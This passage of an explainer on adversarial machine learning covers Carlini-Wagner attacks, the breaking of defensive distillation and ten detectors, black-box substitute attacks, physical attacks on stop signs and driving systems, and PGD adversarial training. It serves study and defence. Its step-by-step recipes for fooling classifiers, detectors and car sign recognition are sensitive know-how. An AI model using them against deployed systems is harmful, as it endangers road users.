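The choice of raw scores over probabilities matters even on an ordinary network. As an image moves in a straight line towards an adversarial example, the target's raw score rises almost linearly. Its probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and steep near the boundary. For one loss based on probabilities, the average slope was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example, a ratio of about half a million. A constant large enough to start the search is then far too large later on, and the search overshoots. In tests on MNIST with random targets, the margin succeeded 100% of the time on raw scores and 44% of the time on probabilities. (The raw-score margin still grows if a network enlarges all its scores, which a later loss corrects.)

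The attack must also keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping values that go too far can leave the optimiser stuck, because a clipped pixel has a slope of zero. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel in terms of a new variable w:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel lies between 0 and 1 for any value of w. For example, w = 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, and w = 2 gives 0.98. The optimiser can then search over w without limits. This step mattered less than the choice of loss, and with the best losses, all three methods tested for limiting pixels gave similar results.

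The four-pixel classifier from the first section shows what c does. Its score was 1.0, its weights were 2, −1, 3 and −2, and the label changed when the score fell below zero. Setting the slope of the objective to zero gives δ = −(c/2) × the weights, which lowers the score by 9c. With c = 0.05, the score falls only to 0.55 and the label stays the same. With c = 1/9, the score reaches zero, and the change has an L2 size of 0.24, which is the distance to the boundary.

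In this linear example, any larger c gives the same answer. In a deep network, a large c makes the first steps follow the steepest drop in the loss, and the search often ends at an image further from the original than necessary. The attack therefore uses binary search to find the smallest c that works, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while values above 1 always succeeded but with larger changes. For 70% of images, the smallest working c gave a change within 5% of the best one found, and for 98% it was within 30%. The attack also starts from several random points near the original image to reduce the risk of a poor local solution.

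The other two norms required changes to the attack. L0 has no slope, so the attack runs the L2 version repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributed least, until it can no longer find an adversarial example. The slope of L∞ depends only on the pixel with the largest change, so an optimiser that reduces that change may increase another pixel's, then alternate between the two. Carlini and Wagner replaced the L∞ norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% after each success.

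### What distillation added

None of the earlier attacks that Carlini and Wagner tried found an adversarial example on distilled networks, while their three new attacks succeeded on every image. The new attacks have no fixed limit on how much they can change an image, so the size of the change is more informative than the success rate. The table gives the average size when the target is a randomly chosen wrong label and the distillation temperature is 100.

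| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation "added almost no value". That fairly describes the MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 the L2 and L∞ changes needed to fool the network grew by about 80%. They were still tiny, since an L2 change of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by less than 3 of the 256 brightness levels.

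They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. As the temperature rose, the old saliency-map attack failed more often, as Papernot and colleagues had found. But the average distance that the new L2 attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05), so the original table had measured the weakness of the saliency-map attack.

The new L0 and L2 attacks also worked on ordinary networks with changes two to ten times smaller than earlier attacks needed. The L∞ attack was about as good as a repeated version of the fast gradient sign method. The L2 attack was typically 10 to 100 times slower than its predecessors, although no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

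### Attacking through a substitute

An attacker can also fool the defended network without using its gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) describes an attacker who can submit images to a model and see only the label it returns. The attacker uses those labels to train a substitute model, creates adversarial images against the substitute, and then uses them to attack the original.

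The attacker must learn enough about the target model from a limited number of queries. The attacker starts with a small set of images, has the target label them, and trains the substitute on the results. The attacker then adds a copy of each image, shifted a small step in the direction that most changes the substitute's score for the assigned label. These copies double the set and help locate the target's decision boundary. The attacker has the target label the copies, retrains the substitute, and repeats the process.

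Papernot and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier they had trained through MetaMind, an online service that kept the model's design and weights hidden. They started with 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad and had 6,400 training images after six rounds. The substitute was only 67% accurate, compared with about 95% for the target, but the target still misclassified 78.72% of the adversarial examples with changes of 0.3 per pixel. A substitute that started from 150 MNIST test images raised that figure to 84.24%. Similar attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google succeeded 96.19% and 88.94% of the time, respectively.

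A change of 0.3 per pixel is large enough to see easily on a digit, and the researchers had created all the target models for the test rather than attacking working products. But the substitutes did not have to resemble the targets closely. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the method to several other types of model and found that neural networks and logistic regression, a linear classifier, could both serve as substitutes for every type except decision trees.

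The attack is a serious problem for a defence like distillation because the defence changes only the target, while the attacker takes the gradients from the substitute. Carlini and Wagner made high-confidence adversarial examples for an ordinary MNIST network and tried them on a second network. When the second network was also ordinary, almost all of the examples transferred once the confidence parameter κ reached 20. Distilling the second network made transfer harder, but 100% of the examples still transferred at κ = 40.

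In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), some of the defence's inventors accepted that attackers could evade the original version. They attributed this to gradient masking and to the transfer of adversarial examples between models. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* also classes distillation as gradient masking. According to *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022), the inventors' revised version added a measure of the network's uncertainty and an extra class for adversarial images.

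### Ten detectors

By then, many researchers had turned from classifying adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. The detectors worked in four ways:

- Three used a neural network trained to recognise adversarial examples. One added an eleventh class to the classifier, one was a separate network, and one read the classifier's inner layers.
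- Three used principal component analysis, which re-describes data as a list of components ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. The designers expected adversarial changes to show up in the components that hardly vary in normal images.
- Two used statistical tests. One compared whole sets of images, and the other, kernel density estimation, measured how close an image's inner representation was to those of training images with the same label.
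- Two altered the process and looked at the result. One blurred the image first, and the other randomly switched off parts of the network, a technique known as dropout, and checked whether the answers agreed.

Carlini and Wagner first tested each detector against an attacker who did not know about it. They then considered an attacker with full knowledge of the detector and, where informative, one who knew its type but not its parameters.

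Several of them failed even the first test. The detector that read the inner layers caught 99% of examples from older attacks, but only 81% from the Carlini and Wagner attack, while also rejecting 28% of normal images. The test that compared whole sets failed to flag 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images. One of the component-based detectors worked on MNIST, but only because MNIST digits have borders that are almost always pure black, and attacks had left faint marks there. On CIFAR-10, adversarial and normal images showed no such difference.

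Other detectors worked when the attacker didn't know about them. One that added an extra class for adversarial images caught 98.5% of the attacks on MNIST. But an attacker with full knowledge of this detector succeeded every time by treating "adversarial" as one more class to avoid.

A separate detector had to become part of the attacker's objective. Carlini and Wagner combined the classifier and the detector into a single function with one additional score:

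score for "adversarial" = (detector output + 1) × highest class score

The detector's output is positive when it rejects an image. If the highest class score is 12 and the detector's output is 0.5, the additional score is 18, so the combined function labels the image "adversarial". If the output is −0.5, the additional score is 6, and the image keeps its ordinary label. An attack that makes the combined function choose the target class has therefore fooled both networks. To attack kernel density estimation, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty that fell to zero only when the image looked more typical than half of the training images. Blurring was even easier to attack, because it amounts to an extra layer at the start of the network.

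The table shows the average L2 change that an attacker with full knowledge needed.

| Detector | Images | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring | MNIST | 2.05 | no increase |
| Extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
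| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Of the ten detectors, only kernel density estimation and dropout forced attackers to make substantially larger changes to images. On MNIST, both pushed the changes close to the point where people would notice them. Kernel density estimation was useless on CIFAR-10, where it scored 80% of adversarial examples as more typical than the original images. Dropout made the necessary changes about five times as large there, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only detector they had not completely broken, and thought randomness was the most promising direction for further work.

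### New rules for testing a defence

The detector with the extra class caught either 98.5% of attacks or none, depending on whether the attacker knew about it. Lowd and Meek had made the same point about spam filters twelve years earlier. Carlini and Wagner now said that anyone proposing a defence should attack it with the strongest iterative method available, then show that an attacker who knows how it works still fails. They accepted the fast gradient sign method only as a first check. They also said that a detector's designers should report how many normal images it rejects as well as how many attacks it catches, and should test on more than MNIST.

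Carlini and Wagner's 2016 papers added two checks. High-confidence adversarial examples made for an undefended network should not fool the defended one, and when an attack fails, the defense's designers should find out why. The second check would probably have exposed distillation's weakness at once, since Papernot and colleagues had already measured the vanishing gradients and attributed them to smoothness.

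Carlini and Wagner also asked researchers to release their code. They had been unable to get it for seven of the ten detectors and had to rebuild them, so some copies may not have matched the originals. The small networks in these experiments are now obsolete, but defences are still difficult to test.

Testers also needed skill to apply the new rules. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector used the same combined function that had defeated the separate network, but the detector caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The measure of uncertainty came from probabilities instead of raw scores, so no single value of c worked throughout the search. They then chose a fixed set of many random versions of the network, summed the ordinary margin loss over all of them, and succeeded 98% of the time. Had they stopped after the first attempt, they would have overestimated the defence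 despite knowing exactly how it worked.

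## Attacks with physical objects: glasses, stop signs and a printed turtle

The attacks in the earlier sections edit the pixel values that a classifier receives. When the classifier gets its images from a camera, an attacker has to change a physical object instead, and cannot control the picture the camera takes of it. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, lenses blur fine detail, and the object's size, angle and lighting differ from one picture to the next. Any of these effects could ruin a pattern that changes each pixel by only a few brightness levels.

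### Photographs of printed images

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and ran Inception v3 on the photographs. They held the phone roughly straight above the page in normal indoor light. Codes in the corners of each page let a program straighten the photograph and cut out the images. They did not adjust the adversarial images to withstand being printed and photographed.

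They compared the fast gradient sign method with two versions that take many small steps. One raises the loss for the correct class, and the other pushes the image towards the class the network gives the lowest probability, which produces mistakes such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane. Each experiment used 102 randomly chosen images. The table shows the network's accuracy when pixel values could change by at most 16 brightness levels. The destruction rate is the share of successful adversarial images that the network labels correctly again after they are printed and photographed.

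| Attack | Clean, photographed | Adversarial, digital | Adversarial, photographed | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Many steps | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The most effective attack on digital images was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues thought this was because many-step attacks rely on subtler patterns, which the printer and camera destroy. When they kept only images that had fooled the network with at least 80% confidence, the destruction rate of the least-likely-class attack rose to 87.5%, while that of the fast method fell to 5.1%. Smaller changes were also more fragile. With a budget of 2 levels, the fast method's destruction rate on random images was 61.1%.

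The network mislabelled almost two-thirds of the photographed adversarial images made with the fast method, but it also mislabelled a fifth of the clean photographs, so the attack accounts for about 43 percentage points of the error rate. The result still showed that some adversarial examples survive being photographed, at least when the camera points straight at a flat page.

### Eyeglass frames

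In the same year, Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. The system mistook the wearer for someone else, and the attacker could choose who that was. Kurakin and colleagues noted that the frames changed few pixels by a large amount, whereas their own prints changed every pixel slightly.

Sharif and colleagues also designed their attack to work in the real world. As Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) explain in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, the attacker collects a set of portrait photographs and searches for one pattern that lowers the loss for the chosen identity across the set. A second term penalises colours that the printer cannot make. For each colour in the pattern, it multiplies the distances to all the printable colours, so the penalty for that colour is zero if it matches any of them.

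The wearer faced the camera from a short distance, with little variation in pose or lighting, and each pair of frames was designed for one attacker's face. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, credits the prints and the eyeglasses with starting the discussion of physical attacks, though neither experiment used a moving camera.

### The case for not worrying

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues published *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. A car films a stop sign many times as it approaches. If an altered sign fools the system only from certain distances, the system will still read the sign correctly in most frames, and the car will stop if it follows a majority vote over recent frames.

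Lu and colleagues tested this on YOLO, a detector. Unlike a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image, a detector searches a scene for objects, draws a box around each and labels it. They made adversarial versions of 100 photographs of stop signs with three attacks. The fast method had a very large budget of 51 brightness levels. They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which for such small signs is like seeing a real one from a few metres away. The table shows how many of the prints YOLO recognised as stop signs.

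| Prints | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% |
| Many steps | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

Two of the attacks roughly halved the detection rate at half a metre, but none made any difference at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely made a mistake. In one case, it labelled an altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and got all the others right.

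They left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact".

The evidence was weaker than the title suggested. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs, so an attack could do little to make detection worse. Lu and colleagues also acknowledged that their attack wasted effort on parts of YOLO's output unrelated to stop signs. Some of their prints even worked better from further away. They had made these with the fast method to attack a separate sign classifier, and at 1.5 metres YOLO found 7% of them, compared with 30% of the clean prints. The patterns on these prints were coarser and easier to see at a distance. Above all, none of the attacks they tested was designed to withstand a change of distance, so the failures did not show that a better attack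 was impossible.

### Averaging over many views

Athalye and colleagues designed such an attack, expectation over transformation (EOT). It looks for one change that works on average over a whole range of views. Write x for the original object or image, x′ for the altered one, and t for a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of lighting. The attack then solves:

maximise, over x′, the average over t of [log P(target | t(x′)) − λ × distance(t(x′), t(x))]

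P is the probability the classifier assigns to the target label, so the first term lowers the average cross-entropy loss for that label over random views. The second term keeps the altered object looking like the original by penalising the distance between the two as they would appear on camera, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The distance is measured in a colour space where equal steps look about equally large to people.

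For a solid object, x is the texture, the coloured pattern that covers its surface. The attack works as follows:

1. Choose the range of views to withstand, including rotation, camera distance, lighting, camera noise and printing errors.
2. Draw a batch of 40 random views and render the textured object in each.
3. Compute the objective for every view and average the results.
4. Work out the slope for each point of the texture, take a small step, and return any impossible colours to the valid range.
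5. Repeat with at least eight new views in the batch.

Step 4 is possible because, in a fixed pose, every pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture points plus a constant. The chain rule can therefore convert slopes with respect to the picture into slopes with respect to the texture.

Suppose an attacker can shift two patches of an object, a and b, by up to 0.1 each in either direction. Seen from nearby, the target's score rises by 3a − 2b. Seen from further away, it rises by a + 4b. An attacker who considers only the near view sets a = 0.1 and b = −0.1, which raises the near score by 0.5 but lowers the far score by 0.3. EOT instead maximizes the average of the two formulas, 2a + b, by setting both patches to 0.1. The far score then rises by 0.5, and the near score still rises, but only by 0.1.

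This is why an attack that works from a wider range of views generally needs a larger change. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) noted that in early demonstrations by OpenAI, a picture of a cat that fooled a classifier at many sizes had only slightly blurred fur, but a version that also fooled it when rotated had obvious marks.

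Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a random target label. Inception v3 gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average, over 1,000 random transformations per image. They then tested ten simulated solid objects with 20 targets each, and the average was 83.4%.

Finally, they 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. They took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it and moving it up and down.

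| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception v3 had labelled ordinary prints of both objects correctly every time. When it did not label the altered turtle a rifle, it often gave a related label, such as "revolver" or "holster".

The turtle answered the objection about angles, but not the one about distance. During the attack, the simulated camera distance varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, a change of 20%, while Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance in their experiment. The turtle also fooled a classifier, not a detector. (The same averaging later defeated defences that transform their input at random.)

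### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested attacks on real stop signs over a much wider range of distances. Their attack also averages over many views, but it combines photographs of real signs with simulated changes, because simulations can miss physical effects. It includes the printability penalty from the eyeglass attack. A mask confines the change to the sign, or to a few areas that look like graffiti, which people are used to ignoring.

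They attacked two small sign classifiers. They tried to make LISA-CNN, trained on American signs, read the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, and GTSRB-CNN, trained mainly on German signs, read it as a speed limit of 80. In the stationary test, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the driving test, they filmed from a car that started about 250 feet away and moved at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The table shows how often the classifier gave the target label.

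| Change to the sign | Classifier | Stationary | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The stationary tests used only 15 positions, so the figures are rough: one photograph changes the result by almost seven percentage points. In the driving tests, a majority vote over frames would not have helped, because the classifier misclassified most of them.

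But Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they cropped less carefully, the art stickers produced the target label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, although the classifiers still mislabeled the sign at least 90% of the time.

In October 2017, Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on Eykholt and colleagues' pictures and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as the normal ones. Lu and colleagues argued that cropping a sign closely and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance, which was the point in dispute. A detector has to locate the sign on its own, and its boxes are never exact, so the pattern is shifted and rescaled when it reaches the labelling stage. They concluded that there was no evidence yet that a physical object could fool a detector.

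Two months later, three of the same researchers produced one in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They made three patterns by minimising the average stop-sign score from Faster R-CNN across frames from 12 videos. All three reliably fooled the detector when pasted into new videos. When they printed the patterns and stuck them to a real sign, two worked only occasionally. The third, by far the most extreme, hid the sign from the detector throughout a video taken from a passing car, though the researchers suspected that a tree behind the sign had helped. Around the same time, Eykholt and colleagues extended their own attack to the YOLO detector.

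The claim that moving cameras make these attacks harmless was refuted after about five months, but part of the argument behind it was correct. A pattern made for a single view usually fails when the view changes, and the stop-sign patterns that worked from many distances were large and visible. Lu and colleagues were also right that fooling a detector is harder than fooling a classifier that is given a neatly cropped picture, and that a car has many chances to see the sign.

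### Patches that do not hide

When a physical change has to be visible anyway, an attacker has little reason to hide it. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made a round sticker that causes a classifier to label a picture "toaster" whatever else is in it. The network VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker beside the banana, it answered "toaster" with 99% confidence.

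The patch p comes from a variant of EOT that also averages over scenes x and positions l:

maximise, over p, the average over x, t and l of log P(target | x with p, transformed by t, at l)

There is no distance term and no ε, so the patch can have any colours, but it covers only part of the image. Because the average includes many scenes, the attacker needs no picture of the target scene and can share one patch for others to print. Brown and colleagues suggested that the patch works because ImageNet classifiers must give one label to a picture that may contain several things, and so learn to pick the most prominent. The patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in at the same size, was much less effective.

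The researchers trained patches on up to five ImageNet networks and tested each patch size on 400 images. A patch also worked on a network left out of training, but it had to be much larger than a change designed for a single image. The printed patch worked in a phone app it was not designed for, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

Brown and colleagues did not require their attack to be invisible, because many systems run without anyone checking each image, and a person who noticed the sticker might take it for art. A defence that only resists small changes to every pixel is not guaranteed to stop a patch. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) moved the sticker from the object to the camera, so the attacker did not need to touch the object.

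### Tests on cars that people can buy

Researchers staged all of these attacks on models they had built or downloaded. Their papers warn that such attacks could cause fatal crashes, but do not trace any real accident to an adversarial sign. Tests on commercial cars are better evidence of the real danger.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled one car in real driving. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, made attacks on driving systems harder but did not stop them.

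The broadest test so far is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Wang and colleagues tested four car models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They concentrated on attacks meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign. The manufacturers keep their software secret, so the researchers used transfer attacks made with public models.

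Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks. Poor reproduction of the attacks probably doesn't explain the gap, because the reproduced attacks succeeded 60.5% to 98.7% of the time on the research models, close to or above the published rates.

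Wang and colleagues think one major reason may be what they call spatial memorisation. Once one of these cars detects a sign, it stores the sign and its location until it has driven past. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and they are independent, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each one succeeds overall only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and an attack with a 50% chance at each one almost never succeeds.

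This is a stricter version of Lu and colleagues' majority vote, since a single correct detection is enough. When Wang and colleagues took the memory into account, the success rates of some published attacks fell from between about 50% and 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. But the same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. Such an attack has to work only once, so with ten independent attempts and a 50% chance at each, it would succeed 99.9% of the time.

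The two complete successes show that a published attack can hide a sign from a car on sale today. The 28 failures do not prove that the cars involved are safe, because no attack in the test was built for their software.

### Stripes and depth

A driving system can also read every sign correctly and still misjudge how far away something is. Many vehicles and robots estimate distance with two cameras side by side. Software matches each point in the left picture to the same point in the right one and measures the shift between them. The smaller the shift, the further away the object:

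distance = focal length × gap between the cameras ÷ shift

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.12 metres, a shift of 12 pixels means the object is 10 metres away. If the object has stripes that repeat every 6 pixels, the software can easily match a stripe to its neighbour. It then measures a shift of 18 or 6 pixels and calculates a distance of 6.7 or 20 metres.

In September 2026, the University of Florida announced in *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* that a team led by Sara Rampazzi had projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. A self-driving system then judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The team found the weakness in multiple sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and a small pattern in the right place could be enough to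 exploit it. The researchers used simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site. The announcement gives no success rates, so it is too early to say how reliable the attack would be on a road.

The team also developed defences. Those for conventional algorithms recognise repeated patterns and keep the software from choosing the wrong match, while those for AI systems change the model itself. Rampazzi pointed out that an ordinary striped fence can cause the same error without an attacker.

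## Adversarial training, the defence built from an attack

Adversarial training tries to remove adversarial examples, whereas defensive distillation only made them harder to find. It attacks the network throughout training and trains it to label the altered images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this in 2014 with the fast gradient sign method. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) then wrote the defence as a single optimisation problem and solved it with a stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD).

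### An attack inside the training loop

Mądry and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause, and looked for the weights θ that make its average small:

minimise, over θ, the average over (x, y) of [the maximum of loss(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε]

The inner problem, in brackets, is the fixed-budget attack from the first section. The outer problem is ordinary training on the worst version of each image. If the inner maximum for an image is small enough, no allowed change can make the network mislabel it. But this guarantee needs the true maximum, which nobody can compute for a large network.

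The outer problem has a complication too. Changing the weights also changes which version of an image is the worst, so a step that helps with the current worst version might not lower the maximum. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, settles this for smooth functions. It says that if there is a single worst version, the slope of the maximum with respect to the weights equals the slope at that version, held fixed. Training can therefore alternate between two operations:

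1. Attack every image in the current batch and keep the altered versions.
2. Update the weights on the altered images, with their original labels.

The theorem does not strictly apply, because networks are not differentiable everywhere and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Even so, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily in the experiments.

### Two steps of PGD by hand

For an L∞ budget, PGD works as follows:

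1. Start from a random change δ, with every entry between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, using only the sign of its slope.
4. Cut back any change larger than ε, and any pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.5, and changing them by a and b gives this loss:

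loss = 1 + 4a − b + 30ab

The slope is 4 + 30b for the first pixel and −1 + 30a for the second. The budget is 0.1 and the step is 0.06. The random start is a = 0.02 and b = −0.04, where the loss is 1.10.

| Step | Slopes | Change after the step | After projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8, −0.4 | 0.08, −0.10 | 0.08, −0.10 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.0, 1.4 | 0.14, −0.04 | 0.10, −0.04 | 1.32 |

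The fast gradient sign method takes one step of 0.1 from the original image, where the slopes are 4 and −1, and reaches a = 0.1 and b = −0.1, with a loss of 1.20. This moves b the wrong way because the method computes the slopes only once, and the slope for b turns positive when a passes about 0.033. Three more steps of PGD bring both changes to 0.1 and the loss to 1.60, the highest loss within the budget. In this example PGD reaches that maximum from every starting point, but in a deep network different starts can end at different maxima.

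### How close PGD gets to the worst case

Adversarial training would protect a network from the wrong images if PGD often missed images with much higher losses. Mądry and colleagues therefore ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few test images. The runs ended at points far apart, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher losses, and that a network trained against PGD would therefore resist all such attacks.

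They acknowledged that isolated maxima with far higher losses could still exist. Misleading gradients would also send every restart in the wrong direction. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, provided better evidence by using a method that doesn't depend on gradients to compute the exact robust accuracy of a small MNIST network trained with PGD. At a budget of 0.1, it was 96.7%, compared with 97.66% under their PGD attack, so the attack failed to find existing adversarial examples for about one image in a hundred. The exact computation took too long at a budget of 0.3 or on larger images.

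The next table gives the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks. Attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as used in training (40 or 7 steps) | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD (100 steps with 20 restarts, or 20 steps) | 89.3% | 45.8% |
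| PGD on a separately trained copy, then transferred | 95.7% | 64.2% |

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network of the same design kept only 3.5% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. PGD with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss did slightly less damage to the adversarially trained network than the strongest attack in the table. Examples transferred from other networks did much less, as is normal when a model's gradients are informative. Mądry and colleagues published both networks and invited others to attack them.

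The MNIST result is less impressive than it looks. The digits are almost pure black and white, so with a budget of 0.3 a black pixel stays at or below 0.3 and a white one at or above 0.7. Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 therefore undoes the attack. The trained network learned a similar rule. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of the three set pixels below a threshold to zero. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) reported that rounding the pixels gives similar robustness without adversarial training. This shortcut doesn't work on photographs, and on CIFAR-10 adversarial training failed on more than half of the images.

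Larger networks did better. A very small network could learn the task from clean images, but when trained against PGD it gave every image the same label. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times as wide raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, and accuracy under the strongest PGD attack from 43.7% to 45.8%. This is probably because a boundary has to be more complicated to stay some distance from every training image than to just separate the classes.

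### Why training on one-step attacks failed

PGD makes training slow, so researchers would have preferred the fast gradient sign method. Mądry and colleagues compared the two on the same wide CIFAR-10 network.

| Training | Clean | Fast gradient sign | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Fast gradient sign | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

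The network trained on the one-step attack did better on attacked images than on clean ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had already reported this effect on ImageNet and called it label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, and the network learns to identify the label from the pattern of that change.

Tramèr and colleagues found that a network can lower its loss on one-step examples either by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface close to each training image, so that the gradient there points in a poor direction for the attack. They called the second outcome a degenerate minimum, which is a form of gradient masking that training produces on its own.

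An Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet against a one-step attack with a budget of 16/256 mislabelled 22.0% of clean images and 26.6% of images from that attack. When the attacker first took a random step of half the budget and then computed the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%. A two-step gradient attack without the random step reached only 58.3%, so a random step helped the attacker more than a step along the gradient near the original image. One-step examples made for an undefended Inception v4 also caused more errors (36.3%) than those made for the network itself.

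The remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds adversarial examples made for other, fixed networks to the training data. The network being trained cannot distort those networks' gradients. For a larger Inception network, the highest error rate under transferred attacks fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. Multi-step white-box attacks still worked.

Three years later, Wong and colleagues revived one-step training. They started each attack at a random point anywhere within the budget of 8/255, then took a single step of 10/255. The resulting CIFAR-10 network kept 46.06% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, and training took 12 minutes. They described the method as equal in effectiveness to PGD training. That holds against the original PGD recipe, which took almost 83 hours and had a reported accuracy of 45.8%. But when they sped up PGD training with the same engineering tricks, it took 69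 minutes and reached 50.69%.

The method was also fragile. Accuracy under PGD was 0.00% when the starting change was zero or the step was 16/255. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness builds up at first, then disappears within a single pass through the training data. They thought the random start helped by showing the network more varied changes.

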